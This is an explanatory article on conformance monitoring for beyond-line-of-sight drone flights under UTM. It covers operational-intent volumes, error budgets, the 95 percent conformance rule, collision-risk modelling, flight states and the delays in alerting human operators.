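# Conformance monitoring of autonomous aircraft and the alert to a human operator

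## Filed intent and the people who watch the flight

Conformance monitoring compares an aircraft's position with the airspace and times that its operator declared before the flight, and reports any deviation. It matters most for drones (uncrewed aircraft) that fly beyond visual line of sight, where nobody working for the operator can see the aircraft or the air around it. Parcel delivery, railway inspection and disaster surveys all require such flights. In the United States, most commercial drones still need an individual waiver to fly this way, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a general rule, Part 108, that would make these waivers unnecessary. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the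 final version was still under federal review, with a deadline of 7 December.

Uncrewed aircraft system traffic management (UTM), rather than air traffic controllers, will coordinate most of these flights. *UTM ConOps v2* (2020), the FAA's concept for low-altitude drone traffic, explains that daily flights could reach into the millions and that the existing control system cannot grow to match at a reasonable cost. UTM, called U-space in Europe, is a set of connected services through which operators share their plans and keep their drones apart, under rules that the regulator sets.

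### One delivery, from filing to landing

Suppose a company wants to carry a parcel from its depot to a landing pad outside a clinic, four kilometres away, leaving at 10:00. Before take-off it files an operational intent, which consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time. These blocks are called 4D volumes because time is the fourth dimension. The company might file three, one above the depot from 10:00 to 10:02, a long one over the route from 10:01 to 10:06, and one above the pad from 10:05 to 10:08. The times overlap because nobody can predict to the second when the drone will pass from one block into the next. ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), the main published standard for these filings, defines each start time as the earliest moment the drone may enter the block and each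 end time as the latest moment it may leave.

The operator works through a service provider, a company or system that files, compares and monitors operational intents. A large operator may act as its own provider. In an FAA scenario near Cleveland Hopkins airport, the operator gives the provider an area and a time. The provider finds out which other providers have flights there and asks them for the matching operational intents, then gathers data on weather, obstacles and airspace restrictions. Once the operator has drawn a path, the provider adds a margin around it for the drone's expected errors and divides the result into volumes.

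The next step is to compare the flight's operational intent with others. Two operational intents conflict if a volume from one shares any point in space with a volume from the other while both are open. If the clinic flight conflicts with a roof inspection, the company can leave later, move its volumes or trim them. It can also ask the inspection firm, through the two providers, to give way. Where the regulator forbids overlaps between flights of equal priority, the ASTM standard gives precedence to the operator that planned first.

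At 10:00 someone at the company, or a program acting for it, tells the provider that the flight is starting. The drone sends position reports, and the provider's software checks them against the volumes. As the drone moves on, the volumes behind it expire and other flights can use that airspace. The drone lands before 10:08, and the provider removes the operational intent from the shared system. A drone is in conformance while it is inside its activated operational intent, as this one was for the whole flight.

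### Why file a volume?

A route would be simpler to file, but no drone follows one exactly. Wind pushes it sideways, satellite positioning has errors, and departures slip, so two aircraft whose routes pass five metres apart on a map could still collide. Some flights, such as a survey that wanders over a field as the work requires, have no route to declare.

Sharing volumes also means that only the provider that creates an operational intent needs detailed performance data for the drone. Other providers compare blocks of airspace, which takes little computing. If operators shared only routes, every provider would need accurate performance data for every other operator's drone to work out how much room it needed. ASTM warns that providers unable to keep up with that variety would fall back on crude assumptions suited to the worst aircraft, and an operator with a precise drone would gain nothing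 from that precision.

But each volume keeps other flights out of air that the drone mostly will not use. Dividing a flight into short pieces reduces this problem. The railway inspection in the FAA scenario, for example, uses 11 volumes, each with its own entry and exit times. Operators therefore have reasons to file both small and generous volumes.

### Who does what

The service provider plans, compares and reports, but does not fly the drone. The FAA makes the operator "ultimately responsible" for keeping clear of other aircraft, terrain and bad weather, and gives the provider a supporting role. The operator must also be able to track the drone and keep it inside its volumes, but may buy a monitoring service for this.

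In the same FAA concept, the person on duty is a remote pilot in command, who watches the drone's position and performance and intervenes if safety suffers. The pilot may be far from the launch site. Under the proposed US rule, as CSIS describes it, operators would instead employ operations supervisors, who answer for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who monitor individual flights. Neither would need a traditional pilot's certificate, and responsibility for compliance would move from the individual pilot to the organisation.

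So the person who receives an alert about the clinic flight may be a pilot with hands near the controls or an employee watching a screen. ASTM deliberately avoids choosing between them by referring in its standard to "UAS personnel", meaning anyone associated with the flight, because operators divide the work so differently. That is sensible in a standard for exchanging data, but it means a provider can deliver a notification exactly as the standard requires to someone who may be unable to steer the aircraft.

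### The layers that prevent collisions

Aviation uses several layers of protection against collisions. *UAS Traffic Management Conflict Management Model*, a joint FAA and NASA document by Johnson and Larrow, adapts for drones a three-layer scheme from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Strategic conflict management takes place before departure and leaves fewer encounters to handle in the air. Separation provision keeps airborne aircraft at a suitable distance from hazards. Collision avoidance takes over when separation has failed.

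For the clinic flight, the strategic layer is strategic deconfliction, which prevents collisions by making sure that operational intents do not overlap. Conformance monitoring runs during the flight. For close range, the drone may carry detect-and-avoid equipment, which senses other aircraft and steers the drone away from them or advises a pilot to do so.

ASTM estimates that strategic deconfliction cuts the probability of a midair collision by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. It says the key variables are how many drones take part and how often flights go wrong.

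The benefit of deconfliction depends heavily on participation, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 90 percent of drones file operational intents, and any two drones are equally likely to meet. Then both drones have filed in only 81 percent of meetings (0.9 × 0.9). Even if deconfliction prevented every collision among those pairs, 19 percent of the original risk would remain, about a fivefold reduction. For a hundredfold reduction on these assumptions, about 99.5 percent of drones would have to file, and none of them could stray from their filed intents.

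Straying from the filed volume removes the protection in much the same way. Two drones whose operational intents do not overlap cannot collide while both stay inside their volumes. Once the clinic drone drifts out of its volume, the provider's pre-flight comparison no longer applies to it, and for a neighbour it is about as unpredictable as a drone that never filed. Unlike with an unfiled drone, however, a provider has its plan and usually its latest position, so the provider can notice that it has strayed and tell people.

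How much protection that adds is less certain than the layered scheme suggests. Johnson and Larrow list conformance monitoring among the tactical services, which keep aircraft apart in flight. ASTM is more cautious. Other providers may use a report of a stray drone to plan around it, but ASTM's standard does not cover using the report for immediate avoidance, and ASTM takes no position on whether the data would be good enough for that.

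The monitor does not always have another safeguard behind it. Johnson and Larrow hold that drones using UTM services still need detect and avoid, partly because a broken data link would cut them off from those services. They allow an exception where the risk is low enough, and the FAA likewise accepts that it may not require the equipment where few people are at risk in the air or on the ground. CSIS reports that the proposed US rule would require drones to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position, but only in the busier controlled airspace around airports (Classes B and C) or over the most densely populated areas. CSIS objects that population density is a poor guide to the chance of meeting an aircraft, since low-flying aircraft can be common over sparsely populated land. The objection seems right, and it matters for monitoring because strategic deconfliction does not account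 for a crop-sprayer whose pilot has filed no plan, and a conformance alert will not reveal it.

### Correcting, warning and keeping a record

Conformance monitoring can serve three purposes, which people often treat as one. A presentation on ICAO's website defines it as real-time alerting "to an Operator or another airspace user", which covers two of them.

One purpose is to correct the drone's course. If a gust carries the clinic flight towards the edge of its route at 10:03, an early notice gives the company a chance to bring it back before anyone else has to react. Johnson and Larrow put this aim first. They propose that the provider alert the operator in stages, starting when the drone has left its planned flight area but is still inside the larger volume that others can see.

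Another purpose is to warn other people. The roof inspection firm next door planned on the clinic drone staying away. Johnson and Larrow propose notifying such neighbours when the deviation poses a credible hazard to them. In the ASTM standard, this is the main function of conformance monitoring for situational awareness (CMSA), the service that detects a departure and tells the operator and nearby service providers. Different operators may use different providers, so the providers have to exchange data. Without that exchange, no provider has a complete picture of the airspace, as ASTM working group co-chair Mike Glasgow explained in *A conversation with Mike Glasgow* (2020), an interview on the website of Wing, the drone-delivery company where he worked.

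The remaining purpose is to measure aggregate conformance, which is how well an operator's flights keep to their operational intents over time. A single excursion may be due to wind. If an operator's drones leave their volumes repeatedly, ASTM suggests looking for incorrectly drawn volumes, a wrong estimate of how precisely the drone flies, or a fault in the operator's procedures. The remedy is then to change the planning, which an alert during a flight cannot do. The aggregate record, in turn, comes too late to correct a flight in progress.

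The FAA has treated these purposes as separable in practice. Slides for its *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation* (2023), an early US trial of drone operators sharing airspace through UTM, show a plan to begin with aggregate conformance monitoring and without CMSA. The early data would test the safety case for strategic deconfliction, and CMSA would get its own safety case later. In such a trial, an operator's long-run record is checked, but nearby operators get no standard live warning when one of its drones strays.

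The same slides overstate what conformance monitoring does when they credit it with "ensuring that all UAS operate within their deconflicted zones". Monitoring only detects and reports when a drone leaves its zone. A person or a piece of software has to act on the report for the drone to go back.

### Telling a person and telling a program

Whether a person or the operator's automation receives the report is often left open. ASTM defines a user notification as information that the provider sends to UAS personnel, to the operator's automation, or to both. It doesn't prescribe a form, so the notification could be a warning on a screen, a text message, an email or a message from one computer system to another.

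A program designed to do so can start a return manoeuvre as soon as the message arrives. A flight coordinator first has to notice the warning, work out which drone it concerns and what has gone wrong, choose a response and send a command, which then has to reach the drone. An email satisfies the definition even if the recipient has stepped away from the desk and nobody corrects the problem.

The pilot and the software can also share the decision. For a related service that warns of approaching aircraft, Johnson and Larrow describe four arrangements: the pilot chooses the manoeuvre, the pilot approves one that the software proposes, the pilot can only veto one that the software is about to carry out, or the software acts with no chance for the pilot to intervene. The more a design leaves to the person, the more its safety depends on how quickly that person responds. For virtual fences, Johnson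 and Larrow therefore advise designers who expect a human response to allow for the response time and the delay of the control link when they decide how close to the boundary the alert should come.

At 16 metres per second, a plausible speed for the clinic flight, a drone covers 160 metres in ten seconds and almost half a kilometre in thirty. It will fly some of that distance before the flight coordinator finishes reading the message. Is telling a person enough when a drone leaves its operational intent?

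## How large the permitted volume is and how often a drone may leave it

The number of alerts a flight coordinator receives depends first on where the operator drew the boundary. If the corridor for the clinic flight is 10 metres wide, ordinary gusts will push the drone out of it on most trips. If it is 500 metres wide, the drone will almost never leave, but the flight will keep other operators out of two square kilometres of airspace. ASTM intends operators to use the smallest volume, in both space and time, that keeps collision risk within the target level of safety, which is the highest risk a regulator will accept.

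### Three errors and a margin for time

ASTM offers total system error, which combines three errors, as one way to work out the size of the permitted volume. Path definition error is the difference between the path the operator intended and the path stored in the drone's software. It might arise because a map places a building two metres from its true position. Flight technical error is how far the drone strays from the stored path under the control of the autopilot or remote pilot. Navigation system error is the difference between the drone's true position and the position its equipment reports.

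Airliners use the same three components in performance-based navigation, but their total is measured during the flight, while a drone operator estimates it before take-off. The boundary therefore depends on a forecast of how well the drone will fly, and the wind on the day may be worse than that forecast allowed for.

If the three errors are independent and average zero, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total is the root of the sum of squares:

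σ_total = √(σ_path² + σ_flight² + σ_nav²)

If the standard deviations are 1 metre for path definition error, 4 metres for flight technical error and 2 metres for navigation error, the total is √(1 + 16 + 4), or about 4.6 metres. A normally distributed error stays within 1.96 standard deviations 95 percent of the time, so the corridor must extend about 9 metres to each side of the centreline. Halving the flight technical error would reduce this half-width to 5.9 metres, while halving the navigation error would reduce it only to 8.3 metres. A better satellite receiver therefore does little to narrow the corridor for a drone that follows its path poorly.

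The formula fails if an error is always in the same direction. Suppose the stored path lies 3 metres to the left of the intended one for the whole flight. With the same 9-metre half-width, the drone spends about 10 percent of its time outside the permitted volume, twice the planned share.

The vertical margin depends on similar factors. ASTM lists how well the autopilot holds a vertical profile, the accuracy of the altitude sensor, errors in defining the profile and, where the operator measures height from the ground, uncertainty about the ground's elevation. The margins can also change along the route, since a drone may hover more precisely than it cruises, and an operator may install extra navigation aids around a busy landing pad.

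The volume also needs a margin in time, mainly because of wind and late departures. At 16 metres per second, a departure 20 seconds late puts the clinic drone 320 metres behind schedule, far more than any sideways error in the example. The volume over its route stays open for five minutes, and the drone needs a little over four minutes to fly four kilometres, so it has about 50 seconds to spare.

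### Flights with a path and flights without one

All of this assumes a trajectory-based operational intent, like that of the clinic delivery, in which the drone tries to follow the middle of a chain of overlapping volumes. The roof inspection next door is area-based. Its operator declares a space, usually one volume for the whole flight, and the drone may go anywhere inside it. The operator can add the total system error outward from the edge of the working area. A 9-metre margin around a roof of 40 by 30 metres gives a volume with a base of 58 by 48 metres, more than twice the area of the roof. A single flight can combine both types, for example by following a corridor to a field and then surveying it.

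A monitor can detect different things in the two types of volume. Sideways drift of 10 metres counts as a departure on the delivery. On the inspection, a failing motor could make the drone drift 10 metres across the middle of the roof and it would still be in conformance, because the operator never said where in the volume it would be.

### What 95 percent allows

*A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, a NASA memorandum by Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2024), quotes the key requirement from the ASTM standard. Operators must construct operational intents so that the drone's actual position is inside them for "at least 95 percent of total flight time". The drone may therefore be outside for three minutes in every flight hour, or 24 seconds on an eight-minute delivery. The clinic drone could cover almost 400 metres in those 24 seconds.

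The requirement applies to the operational intent as a whole, so sizing each dimension for 95 percent is not enough. If sideways, vertical and timing errors are independent and the drone stays within each limit 95 percent of the time, it stays within all three only about 86 percent of the time (0.95³). Reaching 95 percent overall would require about 98.3 percent in each dimension, which would increase the half-width in the example from 9 to about 11 metres.

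The percentage also does not determine how the three minutes are distributed. If the drone's error takes a new random value every second, with a 5 percent chance each time of being too large, the drone will leave its volume about 171 times an hour, mostly for a single second. If each value lasts a minute, as it might with a steady crosswind or a slowly drifting position fix, the drone will still be outside for three minutes an hour on average, but in about three exits of a minute or more. If the error lasts a whole flight, as a wrong altitude reference would, one flight in twenty will be entirely outside the volume and the rest will stay inside.

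A one-second exit is over before anybody can read the alert, and a monitor that waits for an exit to persist would never report it. If the exit lasts a minute, the person watching has time to act, but the drone also has time to reach a neighbour's airspace. ASTM accounts for this difference with a second condition, that the drone should leave its volume "sufficiently infrequently". The overview in its standard does not give a number for that phrase, and one cannot be derived from the 95 percent figure. An operator needs to know how long its drone's errors last as well as how large they are.

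### The record over many flights

The FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024), a checklist for approving UTM services in the near term, reproduces the ASTM procedure for aggregate conformance monitoring. Within a set number of days after each flight, the service provider checks the operator's recent flights as a group against two conformance requirements, one of which is the 95 percent rule. The group covers either a fixed number of days or a fixed number of flight hours, whichever includes more flights. If the operator has fallen short, the provider notifies it of the period reviewed and its performance on each requirement. The matrix does not specify the numbers of days or flight hours.

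The FAA also asks providers to describe how they would find and correct the cause of a persistent problem. The pattern of exits can narrow down the cause, which a poor total alone cannot identify. Frequent short exits on both sides of the corridor suggest that the operator overestimated the drone's precision. Exits always on the same side point to a mapping or calibration error. If the drone keeps arriving before a volume opens or after it closes, the time buffer is too small or the ground crew launches late. Widening the corridor is a reasonable fix only for the first of these problems.

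Pooling flights can also hide a serious failure. If nineteen of twenty equally long flights stay inside the permitted volume throughout and one is outside it the whole time, the average is exactly 95 percent, which passes. A provider that keeps only the average would miss the failed flight, so it should also look at the longest exits.

There is little evidence from practice. The FAA's *UFT Final Report*, on its UTM Field Test, listed aggregate conformance monitoring among the parts of the ASTM standard that still needed work. Since then, the trade news site Unmanned Airspace has reported that the delivery companies Wing and Flytrex make thousands of automatically deconflicted flights a month around Dallas with no airspace conflicts. That is encouraging about planning, but a count of conflicts between plans doesn't measure how often the drones left their volumes, or for how long.

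### Does 95 percent keep drones apart?

In *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction* (2023), Evans, Egorov and colleagues simulated drones that stayed inside their operational intents 95 percent of the time. Deconfliction cut collisions by about 99 percent, both in a simple scenario of out-and-back flights scattered at random and in a mix of deliveries, inspections and other flights over Denver. They tested 99 percent conformance only in the simple scenario, where it made little difference. Participation mattered more. When only three quarters of flights took part, the benefit fell by a quarter in the simple scenario and by 41 percent over Denver.

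Collisions were too rare to count directly, so Evans and colleagues counted approaches within 42.5 metres and multiplied the count by 0.176, the share of such approaches that ended in a collision when nothing kept the drones apart. That share may be different when deconfliction changes how drones approach each other. The result is still plausible, because a drone just outside its volume is dangerous only if another drone is close to the same boundary at the same time.

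An earlier simulation by the same group shows why the conformance percentage alone is a poor guide to safety. In *Evaluation of UTM Strategic Deconfliction Through End-to-End Simulation*, Egorov, Evans and colleagues (2021) simulated about 18 million flight hours with different margins and different errors in speed and heading. Among settings that achieved at least 95 percent conformance, the risk remaining after deconfliction was 2.9 percent of the risk without it when margins were 50 metres with no time buffer, and about 0.005 percent when margins were 600 metres with a 15-second buffer. Both settings meet the requirement, but their risks differ by a factor of more than 500. The wider volumes no doubt achieved much more than the required 95 percent. Neither simulation included weather, which is one of the main reasons real drones leave their corridors.

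#### NASA's collision model

Xue and colleagues set out to connect the 95 percent rule to a target level of safety. The established model, which Reich developed for airliners crossing the North Atlantic, assumes nearly parallel routes, constant speeds and plenty of traffic data. But small drones fly in all directions for perhaps half an hour, and regulators want a risk estimate before they approve the flights that would produce the data.

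The NASA model therefore starts from the volumes. It takes the size, position and opening times of two operational intents and assumes that each drone's position follows a normal distribution, with 95 percent of it inside the volume. It combines the two uncertainties into one and rescales the result to a circle. It then calculates the chance that the drones are close enough to collide, using a collision zone with a radius and height of 10 feet (3 metres). In the horizontal plane the formula is

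P(x,y) = ∫ p(x) dx · ∫ p(y) dy

where p is the standard normal density. Each integral runs from Δ − δ to Δ + δ, with Δ the rescaled distance between the drones' expected positions along that axis and δ half the rescaled width of the collision zone. A third integral of the same form covers height.

Most filed volumes are boxes, while the mathematics needs ellipses. Xue and colleagues calculate the risk once for ellipses that fit inside the boxes and once for ellipses drawn around them, then average the two. They multiply each pair's probability P_i by the time t_i, in hours, for which both volumes are open, add up all pairs, and divide by the total flight time:

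R = Σ(P_i × t_i) / ΣT_j ≤ target level of safety

Here T_j is the duration of flight j. The memorandum does not give a number for the target. To use the method, a provider would run its deconfliction service on realistic test cases and check whether R stays below the applicable target.

The sample calculations compare pairs of non-overlapping volumes, first with no required gap between them and then with one. Each probability is for a single moment while both volumes are open.

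| Layout of the two volumes | No required gap | With a gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At an angle, 500-foot gap | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 4 times |
| At an angle, larger volumes, 500-foot gap | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | about 4 times |
| At an angle, smaller volumes, 500-foot gap | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 25 times |
| Parallel and side by side, 100-foot gap | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ | about 3,700 times |

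Two corridors that share a long wall are by far the worst case, and a gap of only 30 metres almost removes the risk. A rule that only forbids overlap is therefore weak, because it treats this parallel pair as no less acceptable than any other. Xue and colleagues propose requiring enough separation in space or time to meet the target instead. They also propose that the standard specify how a drone's position should be distributed, since requiring it to be inside the volume 95 percent of the time doesn't limit how far away it can be for the other 5 percent.

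The absolute numbers are less reliable than the ranking. For the first pair in the table, the inner ellipses give 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ and the outer ones give 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, nearly eight times as much. The choice of shape therefore affects the result more than the 500-foot gap does.

The units are a bigger problem. Xue and colleagues describe R as collisions per flight hour, and they get 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ for the first pair, whose volumes are open together for one minute in one hour of total flight time. But multiplying a probability at one moment by hours gives the expected time that two drones spend within collision distance. That time has to be divided by the length of each meeting to give a number of collisions. If each meeting lasts half a second, the collision rate is 7,200 times the stated figure. R needs this correction before it can be compared with a target in collisions per flight hour.

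The normal distribution is doubtful as well. It is a better fit for a delivery drone that follows a centreline than for an inspection drone that spends as much time near the edges as in the middle. The deviations in simulations by Egorov and colleagues also seem to have fatter tails than a normal distribution. With moderate errors (standard deviations of 5 metres per second in speed and 5 degrees in heading), their drones needed margins of 48 metres on each side for 95 percent conformance and 82 metres for 99 percent, an increase of 71 percent. Under a normal distribution the increase would be 31 percent. Timing errors and the coarse set of widths they tried may explain some of the difference.

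Xue and colleagues would have operators record each drone's positions and operational intents over time so that the assumption can be corrected. If the drones were inside their volumes less than 95 percent of the time, the risk would exceed the calculated value and the operator would have to change how it draws volumes. If the positions did not follow a normal distribution, the analyst would use a different distribution in the model. Aggregate monitoring would then test the safety calculation as well as the operator. The method applies only where regulators forbid overlapping volumes, and its developers expect it to support only light traffic.

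### What a wider volume buys

In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 4.6 metres, if only sideways errors count and each lasts ten seconds, the number of exits falls quickly as the corridor widens.

| Half-width | Share of time inside | Time outside per flight hour | Exits per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 81% | 11 minutes | 55 |
| 9 m | 95% | 3 minutes | 17 |
| 12 m | 99.1% | 32 seconds | 3 |
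| 15 m | 99.9% | 4 seconds | 0.4 |

If the monitor reported every exit, a flight coordinator responsible for twenty such drones would get about 340 alerts an hour at 9 metres, or one every 11 seconds. Nearly all of them would be for drones that were about to drift back, and people who receive many needless alerts tend to respond worse to the ones that matter. An operator that aims for exactly 95 percent therefore meets the requirement but makes its alerts close to useless. At 12 metres the rate is about one alert a minute.

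A slightly wider corridor raises conformance considerably when errors are small and predictable, but larger or less predictable errors require much more width for the same gain. In the worst conditions that Egorov and colleagues simulated, 95 percent conformance required 146 metres on each side and 99 percent required 274. Over a four-kilometre route, the wider corridor would occupy about 2.2 square kilometres. Other flights would have to wait or go around it, and a drone could be more than 200 metres off course before its monitor reported anything.

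Operators can also save airspace by releasing each volume sooner, without narrowing the margin. *SkyTrakx*, a toolkit for simulating drone traffic (Hsieh, Sibai and colleagues, 2020), sized volumes by reachability analysis, which estimates every position a vehicle could reach from its starting conditions within a given time. The software used simulated flights to estimate how much a drone's path varies, then drew a tube around the planned path that the drone was unlikely to leave. A conservative strategy for dividing the tube covered several waypoints with one large box for a long time, and an aggressive one used many small boxes for short periods.

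With ten drones flying the same loop, the small boxes cut the time for all of them to finish from 486 seconds to 169, but the airspace manager had to check about five times as many boxes per second. The speed-up was smaller in the other layouts, down to 1.3 times with two drones in a corridor. Both strategies start from the same tube, so the shorter waits did not raise the drones' chance of leaving their volumes. Hsieh and colleagues tested this only in simulation, and the tube does not cover hardware failures. ASTM also caps the total number of corners in an operational intent, which limits how finely an operator can divide it.

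Operators still have a reason to draw volumes too large. The provider sends a performance notification when an operator's conformance is too low, but the procedure includes no such notification for an operator that stays inside its volume 99.99 percent of the time because its corridor is half a kilometre wide. That operator has an excellent record and few alerts, while its neighbours face delays and detours.

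## How a departure is detected and reported

Once the operator has drawn the boundary, the service provider's software must check throughout the flight whether the drone is inside it. CMSA, the live monitoring service in the ASTM standard, performs this check. Xue and colleagues count 25 requirements for CMSA, compared with 24 for detecting conflicts between plans and three for aggregate conformance.

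### From position report to notification

ASTM describes one method of detection in detail. The drone reports its latitude, longitude and altitude, and the time of that position. The provider's software checks whether the position is inside any of the volumes open at that time. If it is, the flight is in conformance. If it isn't, the software automatically changes the flight's state to Nonconforming. The provider then adds volumes showing where the drone may go next, and notifies the operator and the providers of nearby flights.

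The comparison covers time as well as space. The volume above the clinic's landing pad opens at 10:05. If a tailwind carries the drone past the end of its route volume at 10:04:50, the software will report a departure even though the drone is exactly on its path.

The drone and the filed volumes must also use the same reference for height. Many small drones measure height from their take-off point, while maps often use the ground or sea level. A provider that mixes references can report a departure that never happened or miss a real one. An earlier NASA specification for service providers therefore required every altitude in the system to refer to one standard model of the Earth's surface (WGS 84).

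The provider cannot detect some departures, because the position it checks comes from the drone itself. Suppose a faulty satellite fix places the drone 15 metres west of its true position. The autopilot steers by the same fix, so the drone flies 15 metres too far east while its reports show it on the centreline. The monitor can detect when a drone follows its path badly, but it needs a second source of position to detect a navigation error.

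The ASTM method also treats a flight as Nonconforming if no report arrives within a set time, even though the drone may be in the middle of its corridor. This is cautious, because the software cannot distinguish a broken radio link from a crash. The right time limit is hard to choose. Suppose the drone reports once a second and the link loses one report in ten at random. The provider will miss two or more reports in a row about 32 times per flight hour, and five or more about once in 31 hours. Waiting for the fifth missing report would remove nearly all these false departures, but the drone would fly 80 metres before the software reacted. Real links often lose many reports together, for instance when the drone is behind a building, so a longer wait removes fewer false departures than this calculation suggests. Routine work can also interrupt the reports, as in NASA's example of a battery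 change partway through an operation.

### Detection by the operator or on board

ASTM also lets an operator detect departures by its own method, instead of relying on the provider, if the aviation authority has approved the method. In a tunnel, under a bridge or inside a transmission tower, the radio link may not carry position reports. A person who can see the drone can then confirm that it is in conformance and enter any departure into the provider's system. The delay then includes the time the person takes to notice and enter the departure.

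A drone can also monitor itself. On-board software compares the drone's position with the volumes and corrects its course, or keeps it inside a virtual fence, in combination with detect and avoid. The software needs no radio link, so it can react sooner and keeps working if the link fails.

With approved on-board monitoring, the operator may have to notify the provider only when the on-board functions fail. The provider then takes no message as a sign that all is well, whereas a provider that relies on position reports treats missing reports as a departure. If the on-board monitor fails and nobody notices, neighbours will keep planning around a corridor that the drone may have left.

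### The five states of a flight

Every operational intent has one of five states, which determines what other providers can see.

| State | How a flight enters it | Airspace shown to other providers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The provider creates the operational intent and finds no forbidden conflict | Planned volumes |
| Activated | The operator's staff or software signal the start, or the drone moves | Planned volumes |
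| Nonconforming | The drone leaves its volumes or its reports stop, or the operator tries to start early, late or in the wrong place | Planned volumes and off-nominal volumes |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to its operational intent | Off-nominal volumes only |
| Ended | The operator no longer needs the airspace | None |

An ordinary flight goes from Accepted to Activated to Ended. The provider's software automatically moves a flight from Activated to Nonconforming and back. For the flight to return to Activated, the drone must be inside an operational intent that has no forbidden conflicts, either the original one or a new one that the provider has checked against other flights.

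A flight can become Contingent from any of the three states listed before Contingent in the table, and after that it can only end. Staff or the operator's software can declare the contingency, or the provider can infer from the drone's equipment data that the operator has lost control. A flight may also become Contingent if the drone has dodged another aircraft and the provider cannot find a conflict-free plan that includes the manoeuvre. As a last resort, the provider makes a flight Contingent when it has been Nonconforming for longer than a set time. A pilot who regains control just after that time has passed cannot resume the flight under the same operational intent.

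The state describes only how the drone's flight compares with its plan, not the drone's health. A drone with an overheating battery may still be exactly where its operator said it would be, so NASA records in-flight emergencies separately.

According to Xue and colleagues, ASTM developed its standard from NASA's specification. The NASA version had a similar final state, called "rogue", which a flight entered after a time-out of 30 continuous seconds or on its fourth departure. The fourth-departure rule would be severe for an operator that aims for exactly 95 percent conformance. In the earlier example with a half-width of 9 metres, the drone left its corridor 17 times an hour, so the fourth departure would come after about 14 minutes.

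NASA's specification also allows an earlier warning than the ASTM definition does. Each flight has a private conformance volume inside the shared one, so the warning can come in stages, as Johnson and Larrow propose. A flight becomes nonconforming when it leaves the inner volume and rogue as soon as it leaves the outer one. Under the ASTM definition, a flight becomes Nonconforming only when it leaves the shared volume.

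An operator can restore the early warning by setting a private boundary. The faster the drone is leaving, the shorter the warning. With boundaries at 9 and 12 metres, the operator gets three seconds' warning if the drone drifts outward at 1 metre per second, but only about a fifth of a second if it turns straight out at 16 metres per second.

### A departure that ends in recovery

Suppose a gust pushes the clinic drone out of its corridor at 10:03, towards the roof inspection. The provider adds an off-nominal volume, which covers the airspace the drone will probably use, or may reach, after leaving its operational intent. The operator expects the drone to recover, so one small box over the excursion and the route back is enough. The box overlaps the inspection firm's volume. The provider would have had to avoid this overlap before take-off, but now it has to show where the drone is going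 even if the volumes overlap.

The provider looks up whom to tell in a shared directory, which records the approximate location of each operational intent and the provider that manages it. Because the locations are approximate, the directory identifies every real overlap but sometimes includes flights that are only close. It also lists providers that have subscribed to changes in the area.

The inspection firm's provider receives the notice and may ask for the off-course drone's current position, which the ASTM standard makes available to other providers only while a flight is Nonconforming or Contingent. The firm's staff or software must then decide whether to land their own drone, move it or carry on. Providers planning new flights must avoid both the original corridor and the new box.

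At 10:03:20 the clinic drone re-enters its corridor. Its provider removes the box, returns the flight to Activated and notifies the inspection firm's provider, which can see that the overlap is gone. The flight's full sequence of states is Accepted, Activated, Nonconforming, Activated, Ended.

### A departure that does not

If a failing motor caused the departure, the first notice may be exactly the same. The inspection firm's provider sees a small box and expects the drone back soon, but the drone cannot fly the return route. The box stays wrong until the provider recognises the fault from equipment data, someone reports it, or the time-out expires. A flight coordinator who knows the motor has failed should therefore declare the contingency immediately.

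When the flight becomes Contingent, the provider replaces both the planned corridor and the first box with off-nominal volumes covering where the drone may now go. These can be precise if the drone is following a known emergency route or landing on the spot. If the operator has lost control, the provider may be able to show only the drone's remaining range. With ten minutes of battery at 16 metres per second, that is a circle with a radius of 9.6 kilometres and an area of about 290 square kilometres. Operators throughout the circle would learn that a drone is out of control, but almost nothing about its location.

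ASTM encourages precision but makes coverage the key requirement. This is the right priority because a small box in the wrong place could lead a neighbour into the drone's path. Position data would help locate the drone, but a failed control link can leave the provider with none to share. As a partial remedy, NASA required at least one contingency plan for each volume before take-off. Each plan paired possible events with a response, and the provider had to send it to nearby providers when the operator activated it. Neighbours would then know what the drone was supposed to do next, although it might no longer be able to do it.

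### Adding up the delay

ASTM lists its time limits in a table, separate from the description of the method. The limits in NASA's specification can be used for a worked example, though they may differ from ASTM's.

| Step | NASA's limit | Distance flown at 16 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The provider becomes aware of the departure | 1 second | 16 m |
| The provider tells nearby providers after changing the state | 2 seconds | 32 m |
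| The provider answers a request for the drone's position | 1 second | 16 m |
| Total | 4 seconds | 64 m |

The inspection firm's provider would learn of the departure within three seconds of the crossing if the state changes as soon as the clinic's provider is aware of the departure. If the inspection firm's provider immediately requests a position, it will have one a second later, but the limits allow that position to be about two seconds old when the clinic's provider sends it. The message also has to travel between the providers, and the inspection firm's provider still has to alert its customer.

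The first limit, one second, is hard to meet if a drone reports only once a second. If the drone crosses the boundary just after a report, the provider has no evidence of the crossing for almost a second. If sending and processing the next report take a further 0.3 seconds, the provider will miss the limit in 30 percent of departures. To meet it, the provider would need more frequent reports, or a drone that sends a message as soon as it crosses.

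NASA regarded the one-second figure as provisional. It also suggested that deadlines should have to be met only 95 percent of the time, to allow for slow networks. If the first two steps each meet their deadline 95 percent of the time, independently of each other, both do so in about 90 percent of departures. In the other 10 percent, the warning may be late, and the 95 percent rule doesn't limit the delay. NASA proposed considering a second, longer deadline for 99 percent of cases, which would make very late messages rare.

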